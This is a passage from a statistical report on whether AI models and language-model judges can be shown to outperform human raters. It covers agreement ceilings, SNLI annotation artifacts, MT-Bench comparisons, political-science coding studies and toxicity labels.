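The confidence score is a lower bound on the probability that the model's lead is not due to chance in which items are in the test set. Xu and colleagues calculate it using Hoeffding's inequality, by which a share measured on N independent items is too high by t or more with probability at most e^(−2Nt²). SemBERT has a much higher score than StructBERT mainly because SNLI has 10,000 test items and SST-2 only 1,821. Both scores use the lower human limit. With the higher limit, the same formula gives about 0.7 for SemBERT and no confidence for StructBERT.

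The score accounts only for the limited number of items, so a confidence of 0.9999 does not make the two assumptions more likely to be true.

### A certified model that is worse than the raters

A model that has learned the raters' common mistakes can pass the test even though it is less accurate than they are. Suppose a dataset has two possible labels and five raters per item. On 90% of items, each rater has a 98% chance of being right. On the other 10%, 60% of raters make the same mistake. The average rater is then right 92.2% of the time (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.4).

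Two raters agree on 91.7% of items, which gives a human limit of 95.7%, or 96.6% when it includes raters' agreement with themselves. A model that always gives the more popular answer matches the majority of five raters almost every time on the easy items and 68% of the time on the misleading ones, or 96.8% overall. This is above both limits, so with enough items the model passes the test. But it is correct on only 90.0% of items, fewer than the average rater.

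Adding raters would make the false claim that the model outperforms human raters look better supported. As the panel grows, the model's agreement with the majority approaches 100%, while the lower human limit stays at 95.7%.

Certification fails in this example because the model repeats every mistake that the majority makes. SemBERT's score on SNLI was 4 points above the lower human limit. If SemBERT repeated all of the majority's mistakes, its accuracy would fall below that limit once the majority was wrong on more than 4% of items. SemBERT might still be more accurate than the average rater, whose real accuracy could be well below the limit, but the test would no longer prove this.

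### Word patterns in SNLI

The crowd workers who created SNLI left patterns that a model can learn. They saw the caption of a photograph, called the premise, and wrote three sentences, called hypotheses: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It predicted 67.0% of the labels correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%.

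The classifier could do this because the workers used similar shortcuts. For false sentences, they often added "no" or "nobody", or said that somebody was sleeping. For sentences that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause. For true sentences, they chose general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged these habits. The example given to workers paired two dogs running through a field with the true hypothesis that there are animals outdoors.

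One pair in the dataset shows how such a pattern could lead a model and the crowd to the same doubtful label. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. The hypothesis that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks" is labeled definitely false. A strict reader might say it could be true, because she may not have sold any yet. A model that has learned to associate "not" with this label will agree with the crowd.

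Gururangan and colleagues also divided the test items into those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those that it got wrong. The best of three more advanced models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on the word patterns. But the second group probably also contains more pairs that are hard for people, which may explain part of the drop.

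Other researchers have confirmed the patterns. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) cites two other papers that found them. One of those papers reported a larger effect in SNLI than in the other datasets it examined. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest clues to a contradiction.

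A model that was never trained on SNLI might share some of these habits. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone that scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. GPT-4's writing therefore seems to have similar patterns, though this doesn't show that GPT-4 would use them to judge sentences.

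None of this proves that the second assumption fails on SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the patterns don't make any single label wrong, and a sentence with "no" in it often contradicts the premise. But a model can use the patterns to predict the recorded label even when that label is wrong. The assumption is therefore least certain for models trained on labels from the same crowd, which include most of the certified models.

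Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some correct labels to check the assumptions. In the invented dataset, the majority of five is wrong on about 7% of items, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 20 of its mistakes, and the model would repeat them all. If the assumption held, the model would have at least a one-half probability of being right on each, so the chance of it being wrong on all 20 would be at most about one in a million. An expert who can reliably spot the common mistake could therefore show in a few days that the certificate is false.

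### Applying the test to preferences

Suppose that raters choosing between two chatbot answers agree 73% of the time, and that a reward model matches their majority vote 75% of the time. The two-point difference doesn't show that the model outperforms the raters, because the upper limit on their accuracy is √0.73, or 85.4%.

The result doesn't show that the reward model is worse than a rater, because the test can only show that a model is better. A fourth rater would be a better comparison. If all pairs are equally hard and errors are independent, 73% agreement means that each rater is right 83.9% of the time, and a fourth rater would match the majority of three 79.2% of the time. The reward model would then score about four percentage points lower than a single rater.

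GPT-4's result in AlpacaEval would not pass either. It scored 69.2% against the majority of three crowd workers. The workers' pairwise agreement was probably between 61% and 64%, depending on how the votes split, which gives a human limit of 78% to 80%.

On some preference data, no model could pass the test. If raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 73% of the time. Even a perfect predictor would match the majority on only 73% of these pairs, so it could not be expected to reach 85.4%. For questions of taste, such as the choice between the two necklace answers, there may be no correct answer to test against.

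### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask a more practical question, which is whether a researcher can justify using a language model in place of another rater. Their test needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, count how many of the remaining raters agree with the model and how many agree with the rater who was left out.
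2. Work out how often the model does at least as well as this rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Run a t-test of whether the model's figure is higher than the rater's figure minus an allowance, ε (epsilon). The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is.
4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

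In the necklace vote, four people chose the long answer and one did not. A judge that also chooses the long answer ties with each of those four people when they are left out, because both agree with three of the four remaining raters. When the dissenter is left out, the judge agrees with all four remaining raters and the dissenter agrees with none of them.

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under this test always predicts the majority vote of all the raters. It never does worse than the rater it is compared with. The result also means that a model gains nothing by being right when most of the raters are wrong.

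The study tested six language models on ten datasets. In MT-Bench, three experts compared pairs of conversations with chatbots. The experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, and GPT-4o matched their majority 68% of the time. GPT-4o was slightly better than people by the usual comparison, but it did not beat any of the three experts in the test, even with an allowance of 20 percentage points. On yes-or-no questions about how climate articles frame their subject, the figures were similarly close, at 79% for pairs of raters and 80% for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o beat all four raters with an allowance of 15 points.

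Part of this contrast may come from the number of items each rater labelled, which was about 1,900 in the climate data but only about 80 in MT-Bench. A real difference is harder to detect with fewer items.

In the final version of the paper, at least one model passed the test on nine of the ten datasets with at least one prompting method. This result depends on the allowance, which Calderon and colleagues suggest setting at 20 points for expert raters, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowd workers. With an allowance below 5 points, the four models they examined failed on every dataset except one, where the task was to give the star ratings of restaurant reviews. Passing therefore usually meant that a model was not much worse than a rater. For claims that a model outperforms people, the researchers recommend an allowance of zero and, where possible, known correct answers.

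A model can also pass the test while barely distinguishing between items. In a dataset of text summaries, experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. The open-weight model Mistral passed on this criterion because it also usually gave the top score. Across the whole dataset, its scores correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.12). Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight when labels are this unbalanced.

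### Correcting a score for errors in the labels

Qu and colleagues used their estimate that each travel expert was right 83.9% of the time to correct their scoring formula's 60.29% agreement with the experts' labels. If the formula is right with probability x and an expert with probability r, and there are three possible labels, they agree with probability

x × r + (1 − x) × (1 − r) / 2

The first part covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both choose the same wrong label. With r at 0.839, an agreement of 60.29% gives an x of about 68.9%, which Qu and colleagues describe as 82.1% of the human ceiling.

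This correction is too large because the labels are majority votes. Raters could also answer that neither itinerary was good enough, and Qu and colleagues left out pairs without a majority for one of the two itineraries. Under their assumptions, if one itinerary really is better, such a majority favors it about 98% of the time. The corrected accuracy is then about 61%, almost the same as the raw score, which has a 95% interval from 53% to 67%.

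For a stronger model, the mistake could lead to a false claim of superhuman accuracy. If a model matched 80% of the majority votes, the formula would put its accuracy at 95%, above the experts' 83.9%. If it matched 90%, the formula would give an impossible accuracy of 108%.

Qu and colleagues checked their assumptions by predicting how often all three experts would agree. They predicted 59.4%, and the actual figure was 59.0%. But this check can't rule out very different explanations. If experts had the same pairwise agreement but were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided between two labels on the rest, all three would still agree on 57.5% of pairs. The check also can't detect mistakes that the experts share.

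### Separate raters for the ceiling and the score

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied how well any model could predict the emotion label that a randomly chosen rater gives a text, without assuming that each text has one correct label. This is the individual target, so the ceiling is the share of raters who choose a text's most popular label, averaged across texts.

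The main dataset, GoEmotions, has only about 3.4 raters per text, so treating their vote shares as those of all possible raters overstates agreement. If 80% of all possible raters prefer one of two labels, three raters will be unanimous 52% of the time. Averaging the larger vote share over many such texts gives a ceiling of 84%, although the true ceiling is 80%.

Using the same votes to set the ceiling and score the model is also a problem because the ceiling then partly reflects chance variation in those votes. Inoshita therefore divides each text's raters into two groups, estimates the ceiling from the first group's labels, and scores the model against the second group's.

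If a model scores above the ceiling by more than chance can explain, Inoshita treats the result as a sign of a possible problem, not as evidence of superhuman performance. The ceiling estimate may be too low, the test labels may have leaked into the model's training, or the ceiling and the score may refer to different targets. This rule is sound for a model that doesn't know who the rater is. But a typical rater also scores below the ceiling, so a model can outperform that rater without exceeding it. With an 80–20 split, a model that scores 75% is above the 68% of a single rater but still below the ceiling.

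The accuracy ceiling was hard to estimate. With seven emotion categories, one method of calculating it from the votes gave 74.2% and another gave 60.9%. The classifier that Inoshita tested was right 61.2% of the time, which is 13 points below the first estimate and slightly above the second. When he also tried to remove careless labels, his estimates of the share of the classifier's errors that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to 103%. He considers it safe to conclude only that at least about a third of its errors were unavoidable.

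### What each method treats as the truth

The invented dataset, in which 10% of items mislead most raters, shows how much the assumptions about truth matter. The model there is right 90.0% of the time and the average rater 92.2%. With enough items, the four methods would give these results:

| Method | What it treats as the truth | Result for the invented dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | One correct label per item, which nobody knows | Model certified, with 96.8% against a limit of 95.7% |
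| Calderon and colleagues | The other raters' labels, as a substitute for correct ones | Model passes, even without an allowance |
| Qu and colleagues | One correct label per item, which every rater is equally likely to give | Model right 98% of the time, raters 96% |
| Inoshita | The spread of labels among all possible raters | Model exactly at the ceiling of 94.2%, no alarm |

The calculation for the third row uses two possible labels and the model's agreement with single raters, which avoids the mistake about majority votes. It still ranks the model above the raters because it assumes that raters' errors are independent and equally likely on every item.

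Only Inoshita's result is correct without qualification, because it concerns only how well the model predicts raters. Calderon and colleagues' result is also correct about prediction, but it misleads if a researcher treats the other raters' labels as the truth. The other two methods are meant to estimate how often the model is right, and both rank it above the raters when it is right less often than they are.

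## Where the model's advantage lies: contested and unanimous items

A single score for a whole dataset doesn't show which items a model gets right. A model that matches the majority about as often as a person does may perform like a person on all items, or it may do better than a person on items that divide raters and worse on items that everyone finds clear.

### Sorting SNLI by the raters' votes

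Elangovan and colleagues argue that models used as judges often fit the second description. They grouped items by the share of raters who chose the most popular label. In SNLI, where five raters judged each pair of sentences, this share is 100% for a unanimous vote and 80% for a 4–1 vote. They then ran Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, 20 times on each pair and took its most frequent answer. For each group, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha among the raters and between Claude's answers and the raters' majority labels.

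| Raters' votes | Share of items | Alpha between raters | Alpha between Claude and the majority | Claude matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 76% |
| Unanimous | 55% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 80% |
| Four of five agree | 28% | about 0.4 | 0.62 | 76% |
| Three of five or fewer agree | 15% | 0.03 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over all items, Claude seems to agree with the raters almost as much as they agree with each other. It agrees with them far less than they do with each other on unanimous items, but far more on the most contested ones. In MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, Claude's agreement with the raters was slightly higher overall than their agreement with each other (0.72 against 0.70), but again lower on unanimous items (0.83 against 1.00).

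Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy items make the model falsely appear to approximate the human majority. They argue that if it did, the gap would almost disappear on items where all raters agree.

They also simulated two raters and a labeller that chose one of two labels at random. When the raters disagree, the labeller always matches one of them, so it can't do worse than they do. Over a whole set of items, it matches a human label half the time, so it looks better than the raters whenever they agree on fewer than half of the items.

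### How the sorting creates the pattern

The raters' alphas in the table don't measure how good the raters are, because sorting the items by how the raters voted fixes the alphas in advance. On any 4–1 vote, as in the necklace example, exactly 60% of pairs of raters agree. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, so alpha has to be about (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.4. On unanimous items, every pair agrees, so alpha has to be 1.

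A perfect judge would show the same pattern. In the earlier example, three raters are each right 80% of the time, with two possible labels and independent errors. They are unanimous on 52% of items, and the table shows who would agree with whom.

| Items | Two of the three raters agree | A fourth rater matches the majority | A perfect judge matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 100% | 79.1% | 98.5% |
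| Split 2–1 | 33.3% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| All | 68.0% | 73.8% | 89.6% |

The perfect judge scores slightly below the raters on unanimous items and 47 points above them on split ones. The fourth rater, who is no different from the other three, appears 21 points worse than them on unanimous items and 35 points better on split ones. All items in this example are equally hard, and the split ones are just those on which a rater happened to make a mistake.

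The random labeller benefits from the same effect. With two labels, interchangeable raters should agree at least half the time. If they agree less often than that on a set of items, somebody very likely selected those items because raters disagreed on them. The simulation's warning therefore applies more to sorted data than to ordinary datasets.

Selection can't explain Claude's 80% on unanimous SNLI items. Five raters almost never make the same mistake by chance, so a perfect judge would match nearly all of their unanimous votes. An ordinary sixth rater would also do better than Claude. If all SNLI items were equally hard, the raters' agreement would imply that each of them was right about 88% of the time, and a sixth rater would also match their unanimous votes about 88% of the time. If some items are easier, the sixth rater's match rate is higher, because raters are more likely to be unanimous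 on easy items.

### Sorting with some raters and scoring with others

A fairer design uses different raters to classify the items and to measure agreement. With five votes per item, a researcher can use three to decide whether the item is clear or contested, then check whether the fourth vote and the model's prediction each match the fifth. The researcher repeats this for every way of assigning the five raters to these roles.

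The published SNLI vote shares are enough to calculate the result for the human raters. In a 5–0 vote, the three sorting raters are always unanimous and the other two agree. In a 4–1 vote, the sorting raters are unanimous only when the dissenter is not among them, which happens four times out of ten, and the other two then disagree. Adding up all the cases gives the figures below. Claude's scores are ranges because the published results don't include which label it chose when it missed the majority.

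| Three sorting raters | Share of items | The other two raters agree | Claude agrees with one of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | about 69% | 83% | 71–74% |
| Split | about 31% | 70% | 60–65% |

Human agreement now drops from 83% on clear items to 70% on contested ones, instead of from 100% to 40% or less. Claude's apparent lead on contested items disappears. In both groups it predicts a rater less well than another rater does, by between 9 and 12 points on clear items and between 5 and 10 on contested ones. Elangovan and colleagues were therefore right that the overall alphas make Claude look better than it is.

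Claude's result looks flattering mainly because the two alphas measure agreement with different targets. The 0.68 measures agreement between single raters, while Claude's 0.63 measures its agreement with a majority. A single SNLI rater matches the majority of the other four about 84% of the time, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.76. On MNLI, comparing raters with the majority turns Claude's small lead into a deficit, since a rater matches the others' majority about 85% of the time and Claude 82%.

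Claude's deficit may be due to the prompt rather than to bad reasoning about the sentences. The prompt asked whether the hypothesis was "logically false", a stricter standard than many SNLI raters seem to have used. In the earlier example of the woman selling bamboo sticks, a strict reader would reject the crowd's label. The prompt also told Claude not to write out its reasons, and Elangovan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise prompts for each model.

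Unanimous items can also differ from contested ones in more than difficulty. SummEval is a dataset of news summaries that three experts scored from 1 to 5. On coherence, Mistral Large, another language model, agreed more closely with the experts' median on the summaries that divided them most (alpha of 0.55) than on those where they were unanimous (0.35). The experts agreed most often at the ends of the scale, and their median was 5 for over 24% of summaries. Mistral never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5. Its rank correlation with the experts was still slightly higher on the unanimous summaries (0.62 against 0.57), so its low alpha there probably comes largely from avoiding extreme scores, which a developer could try to correct with a different prompt.

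### GPT-4 and human raters on MT-Bench

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published an influential early comparison of an LLM judge with human raters, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six chatbots. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen rater 85% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues took this to mean that GPT-4's judgments closely match those of most people.

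Both figures measure agreement with a single random rater, so GPT-4 does not have the advantage of being compared with a majority. Its score is also within the possible range. When two raters agree 81% of the time, the highest possible accuracy in predicting one rater's choice is between 81% and 89%.

However, both figures leave out ties. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. Its verdict often changed when the answers were similar in quality. In a separate test on pairs of answers by the same chatbot to the same question, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. The 85% therefore excludes comparisons on which GPT-4 was inconsistent, but human raters who were unsure and still picked an answer were counted. Leaving out ties reduced the number of comparisons between GPT-4 and people from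 1,343 to 859.

With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a rater 66% of the time on the first part of the questions, and raters agreed with each other 63% of the time. On the second part, the figures were 66% and 67%. By this measure, GPT-4 was level with a human rater. Even its four-point lead without ties is uncertain, because the raters' 81%, based on 479 comparisons, has a margin of error of at least 3.5 points.

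Zheng and colleagues also sorted the comparisons by which two chatbots wrote the answers. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for evenly matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. This suggests that clear items are easier to judge. It is better evidence than sorting by the votes on each item, because one rater's mistake hardly changes how evenly matched two chatbots appear.

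When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake in their choice. But GPT-4's judgments come with a written explanation, and nobody tested how many raters would have switched after reading an equally fluent argument for the opposite choice.

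Elangovan and colleagues reused GPT-4's verdicts for three pairs of chatbots and sorted the comparisons by the raters' votes. They found the same pattern as in SNLI. For Claude v1 against GPT-3.5, for example, overall alpha was 0.40 between raters and 0.54 between GPT-4 and the majority. On unanimous comparisons, the two values were 1.00 and 0.25, and on contested ones they were −0.02 and 0.58.

The groups are small, though, with 14 unanimous comparisons and 21 contested ones in this case. Alpha, like kappa, is also misleading when nearly all votes go the same way. In the 26 unanimous comparisons between GPT-3.5 and a weaker chatbot called Alpaca, GPT-4 matched the raters 22 times, yet its alpha was −0.05.

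Across all three pairs of chatbots, GPT-4 matched the raters' vote in 40 of the 51 unanimous comparisons (78%) and the majority in 39 of the 59 comparisons where between 60% and 80% of raters agreed (66%). If two raters agree about 65% of the time and all comparisons are equally hard, another rater would match a unanimous panel about 79% of the time. GPT-4's result on unanimous comparisons is close to that, unlike Claude's on SNLI. If some comparisons are easier than others, another rater would do better than 79%. GPT-4 could then be slightly worse than another rater, but 51 comparisons are too few to detect a small difference.

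### Fourteen political-science studies

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated the text classification from 14 published political-science studies. They drew 100 texts from each study and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent. Thirteen language models and three human coders answered independently, using the same written instructions (the codebook). The models ranged from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

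Nakamura and colleagues compared each model with individual coders, not with their majority, so the human and model figures both measure agreement with a single coder. They then split the studies into two equal groups by how well the coders agreed.

| Studies | Alpha between human coders | Alpha between a model and a coder (all models except Mistral 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
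| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

In the second group, all twelve models agree with a coder more closely than the coders agree with each other. But sorting affects this result too. With only 100 texts per study, alpha between coders depends partly on chance, and studies where it came out low by chance are more likely to end up in the lower group. The same chance variation affects the models' alphas less, so the models look too good in the lower group and too bad in the higher one. Averaged over all 14 studies, alpha is about 0.45 between coders and between 0.38 and 0.54 for each of the twelve models. Recent models therefore agree with a coder about as well as another coder does.

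Scoring the models against the majority of the three coders raised their alpha by 0.08 on average, although the models' answers did not change. If Nakamura and colleagues had compared this higher figure with agreement between single coders, they could have reported that many models outperformed people. Taking the models' majority vote instead raised agreement with individual coders by 0.07, so voting helps models about as much as it helps people.

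The three coders were the authors, who are PhD students in political science. They knew their hypotheses while coding and had drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, which might have produced wording that suits language models. They also skipped the usual training and discussion of difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more often.

Several checks reduce these concerns. In the three studies where the original coders' labels were available, the authors disagreed with those labels no more than with each other. They also tried three further datasets with codebooks written by other researchers. In one of these, on nostalgia in party politics, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 27B had alphas of 0.54 and 0.57 with the original coders, compared with 0.56 among the coders themselves.

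### Clear and ambiguous texts

Nakamura and colleagues sorted the texts using two coders at a time, calling a text clear if the two agreed and ambiguous if they did not. They then scored the models against the third coder. If all texts were equally hard and coders' errors were independent, the third coder's label would be equally predictable on clear and ambiguous texts, and the models would score the same on both.

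Some texts really are harder to classify. The models' average agreement with the third coder fell from about 89% on clear texts to 66% on ambiguous ones in the studies with higher human agreement, and from about 81% to 65% in the other studies.

On clear texts, where two coders agreed, the third gave the same label about 92% of the time in the studies with higher agreement and 81% in the others. The average model scored about three points below a human coder in the first group and level with one in the second. Ambiguous texts allow no such comparison, because when two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them must match the third, so their average agreement with the third is always 50%. A fourth coder would be needed to judge whether the models' 65 or 66% on these texts is good.

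For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues recruited five experts on the subject to label the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. They sorted the texts by the models' answers, so the sorting didn't force the experts to agree or disagree.

| Pair | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and expert | 93% | 60% |
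| Expert and coder | 90% | 56% |
| Expert and model | 90% | 56% |
| Coder and model | 96% | 58% |
| Coder and crowd worker | 66% | 51% |

Models and coders matched the experts equally often. On the difficult texts, two experts agreed only slightly more often than coin flips would, so expertise did not resolve the disagreement. These figures come from only 40 texts.

The crowd workers in the last row were among 165 people whom Nakamura and colleagues recruited online. Across the 14 studies, the crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did. In the two studies in the table, they matched a coder 66% of the time even on the clearer texts, where the models reached 96%. So the same model can look far better than human raters when compared with crowd workers, but only equal to them when compared with careful coders.

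### Disagreement between models as a warning sign

The 13 models also disagreed more among themselves on texts that divided the three coders. In the studies with higher agreement, the average disagreement between models on the divided texts was about what an 11–2 vote would produce, and on unanimous texts it was less than a third of that. Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest running several models and having people review the texts on which the models disagree.

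A study of image recognition seems to contradict them. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight models on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and on FER+, a set of faces with different expressions. All eight models gave the same label to 50.4% of the photographs and 33.5% of the faces, even though people had disagreed about these images. Singh and Pakrashi conclude that agreement between models is not a reliable sign that an image is clear.

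The 50.4% exaggerates the problem because each photograph had about 51 raters and a single dissenting vote counts as human disagreement. If every rater mislabeled 2% of photographs at random, 51 raters would be unanimous on only 0.98⁵¹, or 36%, of them, which is also the unanimous share in the data. Many of the photographs may therefore count as contested only because of a stray click. Only eight of the 5,044 photographs in this group received a wrong label from most of the models.

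Faces had at most ten raters, so a stray click is less likely to explain those results. People had disagreed about 88% of the faces that the models disagreed about, but also about 59% of the faces that all the models agreed on. A researcher can therefore use disagreement between models to find contested items, as Nakamura and colleagues propose, but would miss many others. The vision models had learned from a single label per image, which gave them no information about how divided people were.

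### Model error or ambiguous instructions

Elangovan and colleagues treat a unanimous human vote as the correct answer, so they count it as an error when a model disagrees with it. Nakamura and colleagues point out that models and people have trouble with the same texts, and attribute much of the disagreement between models and people to ambiguity in the texts or the codebook.

Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the disagreement between models and human coders. A model was more likely to disagree with a coder on an ambiguous text, but most mismatches were on clear texts, which were far more common. Clear texts are those that two coders had labelled the same way. In the studies with higher human agreement, each 100 texts produced about ten mismatches between a model and the third coder on clear texts and four on ambiguous ones. In the other studies, there were about 14 and nine. Human coders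 also sometimes disagree with two colleagues who agree, so only the models' excess over the human rate could point to a weakness in the models. That excess was about three points in one group of studies and zero in the other. For Claude on SNLI, it was 9 to 12 points.

The difference may come from newer models or from better instructions. Nakamura and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on one low-agreement task, classifying advisers' papers from international crises during the Cold War. They wrote a new codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and the coders and models classified the same texts again. Alpha between the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Mistral 7B and one other small model did worse than before, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

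The coders' own improvement is weak evidence because they wrote the new rules and had already seen the texts. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from unclear instructions, at least on this task. A similar test for SNLI would give Claude the instructions and examples that the crowd workers saw. If its agreement on unanimous items rose from 80% to about 90%, most of its apparent errors would have come from applying a different standard.

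The two interpretations also lead to different ways of handling contested items. Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that groups items by their majority or median label, then compares the full spread of human labels in each group with the spread of the model's labels. Always giving the most popular answer helps a model predict the majority, but the model does badly on this measure because its labels vary less than people's do.

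Nakamura and colleagues instead leave ambiguous texts undecided and report a range. If 30 of 100 texts clearly discuss a topic and another 10 are ambiguous, the range is 30% to 40%. This avoids treating a narrow majority as the truth, but somebody still has to decide which texts are ambiguous.

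## Toxicity labels: good prediction of the majority, poor prediction of individuals

A website that removes abusive comments has to decide about every comment, even the ambiguous ones. Developers train classifiers to make these decisions using comments that several people have labelled toxic or not toxic, and they usually test the classifiers against the majority label.

Suppose 70% of all possible raters call a comment toxic and 30% don't, so two raters agree about it 58% of the time. As with the 80–20 votes earlier, a classifier that sides with the majority has corrected a mistake only if the other 30% were mistaken. We can't tell from the labels whether they were, because the split would be the same if 30% of raters would never call this comment toxic or if every rater thinks it is toxic but clicks the wrong option 30% of the time.

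### Asking the same rater twice

A researcher can tell these cases apart by showing raters the same comment again later. In the table's mixed case, 75% of raters think the comment is toxic, 25% don't, and everyone gives the label opposite to their own view 10% of the time. This too gives 70% "toxic" labels, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

| Cause of the 70–30 split | Two raters agree | One rater repeats their answer | Raters whose usual answer is "toxic" |
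|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with firm opinions | 58% | 100% | 70% |
| Firm opinions and some slips | 58% | 82% | 75% |
| One shared opinion and many slips | 58% | 58% | 100% |

If raters disagree only because of slips, the developer should collect more labels and use the majority. If they disagree because groups of them hold firm opinions, more labels only give a more precise estimate of each group's size. The developer then has to decide whose opinion should count, or let users set their own filters.

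When raters see an item twice, they may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on the human labels used to train chatbots, therefore recommends putting at least 20 other items between the two showings. It also recommends repeating 15 to 20 items per rater. That is enough to spot someone who answers at random, but if a rater's true rate of giving the same answer is 82%, an estimate from 20 items has a margin of error of about 17 points.

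Consistency also doesn't prove that a rater understood the question as intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater taking "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. Each could answer consistently while judging a different quality.

### Scoring a classifier against individuals

Gordon and colleagues used repeated questions to build a new way of scoring classifiers, which they call the disagreement deconvolution. It compares the classifier with each rater's primary label, meaning the answer that the rater would give most often if they saw the comment many times and forgot their earlier answers. With two possible labels, it works as follows:

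1. Measure how often raters contradict themselves when they see the same comment again. Call this share r.
2. Calculate the slip rate, f. Raters contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers is a slip, so r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
3. Remove the slips from the vote. If a share p of the labels are "toxic", the estimated share of raters whose primary label is "toxic" is (p − f) / (1 − 2f), or zero if this is negative.
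4. Draw labels at random from the corrected split and score the classifier against them.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Four to ten people had rated each comment, and the data included about 100,000 repeated labels. Few comments had enough repeats to analyse separately, so they grouped comments with similar votes. In the group where 55 to 60% of labels were "toxic", raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a slip rate of 17.6%. After the correction, a 6–4 vote for "toxic" becomes an estimated split of about 65–35 in primary labels.

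On such a comment, raters would contradict themselves about 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) if slips caused all the disagreement, and never if their opinions were completely firm. The actual rate of 29.1% suggests that slips and lasting disagreement both contribute a lot.

The researchers then tested a classifier with a popular design from a public competition on this dataset. They also scored an imaginary predictor that always gives the majority's answer. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

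| Predictor and measure | Against majority labels | Against estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Classifier: share of flagged comments labelled toxic | 52.7% | 51.4% |
| Classifier: share of toxic labels it catches | 82.7% | 49.9% |
| Perfect majority predictor: AUC | 1 | 0.734 |
| Perfect majority predictor: share of flagged comments labelled toxic | 100% | 77.4% |
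| Perfect majority predictor: share of toxic labels it catches | 100% | 49.4% |

The paper's abstract reports a drop from 0.95 to 0.73, but the first figure is the best published classifier's score against majority labels, and the second is the perfect predictor's score against individuals. The drop from 0.973 to 0.726 is for a single classifier.

The last row of the table explains most of the drop. Even after the correction for slips, about half of all "toxic" labels are on comments that most raters consider acceptable. A classifier can match these labels only by contradicting the majority, so a better model of the majority would not help.

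A classifier could exceed the perfect predictor's AUC of 0.734, although Gordon and colleagues describe that predictor's scores as the highest any classifier could reach. Their perfect predictor gives only yes-or-no answers, so a classifier that scored each comment by the share of people who find it toxic would rank the comments better.

The gap between predicting the majority and predicting individuals also looks much smaller when measured by accuracy. The published scores imply that a perfect majority predictor would match about 90% or more of individual labels, because most comments are plainly harmless. But a classifier that never flagged anything would score only a few points lower, so accuracy is a poor guide to performance on comments that raters disagree about.

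### How well the correction works

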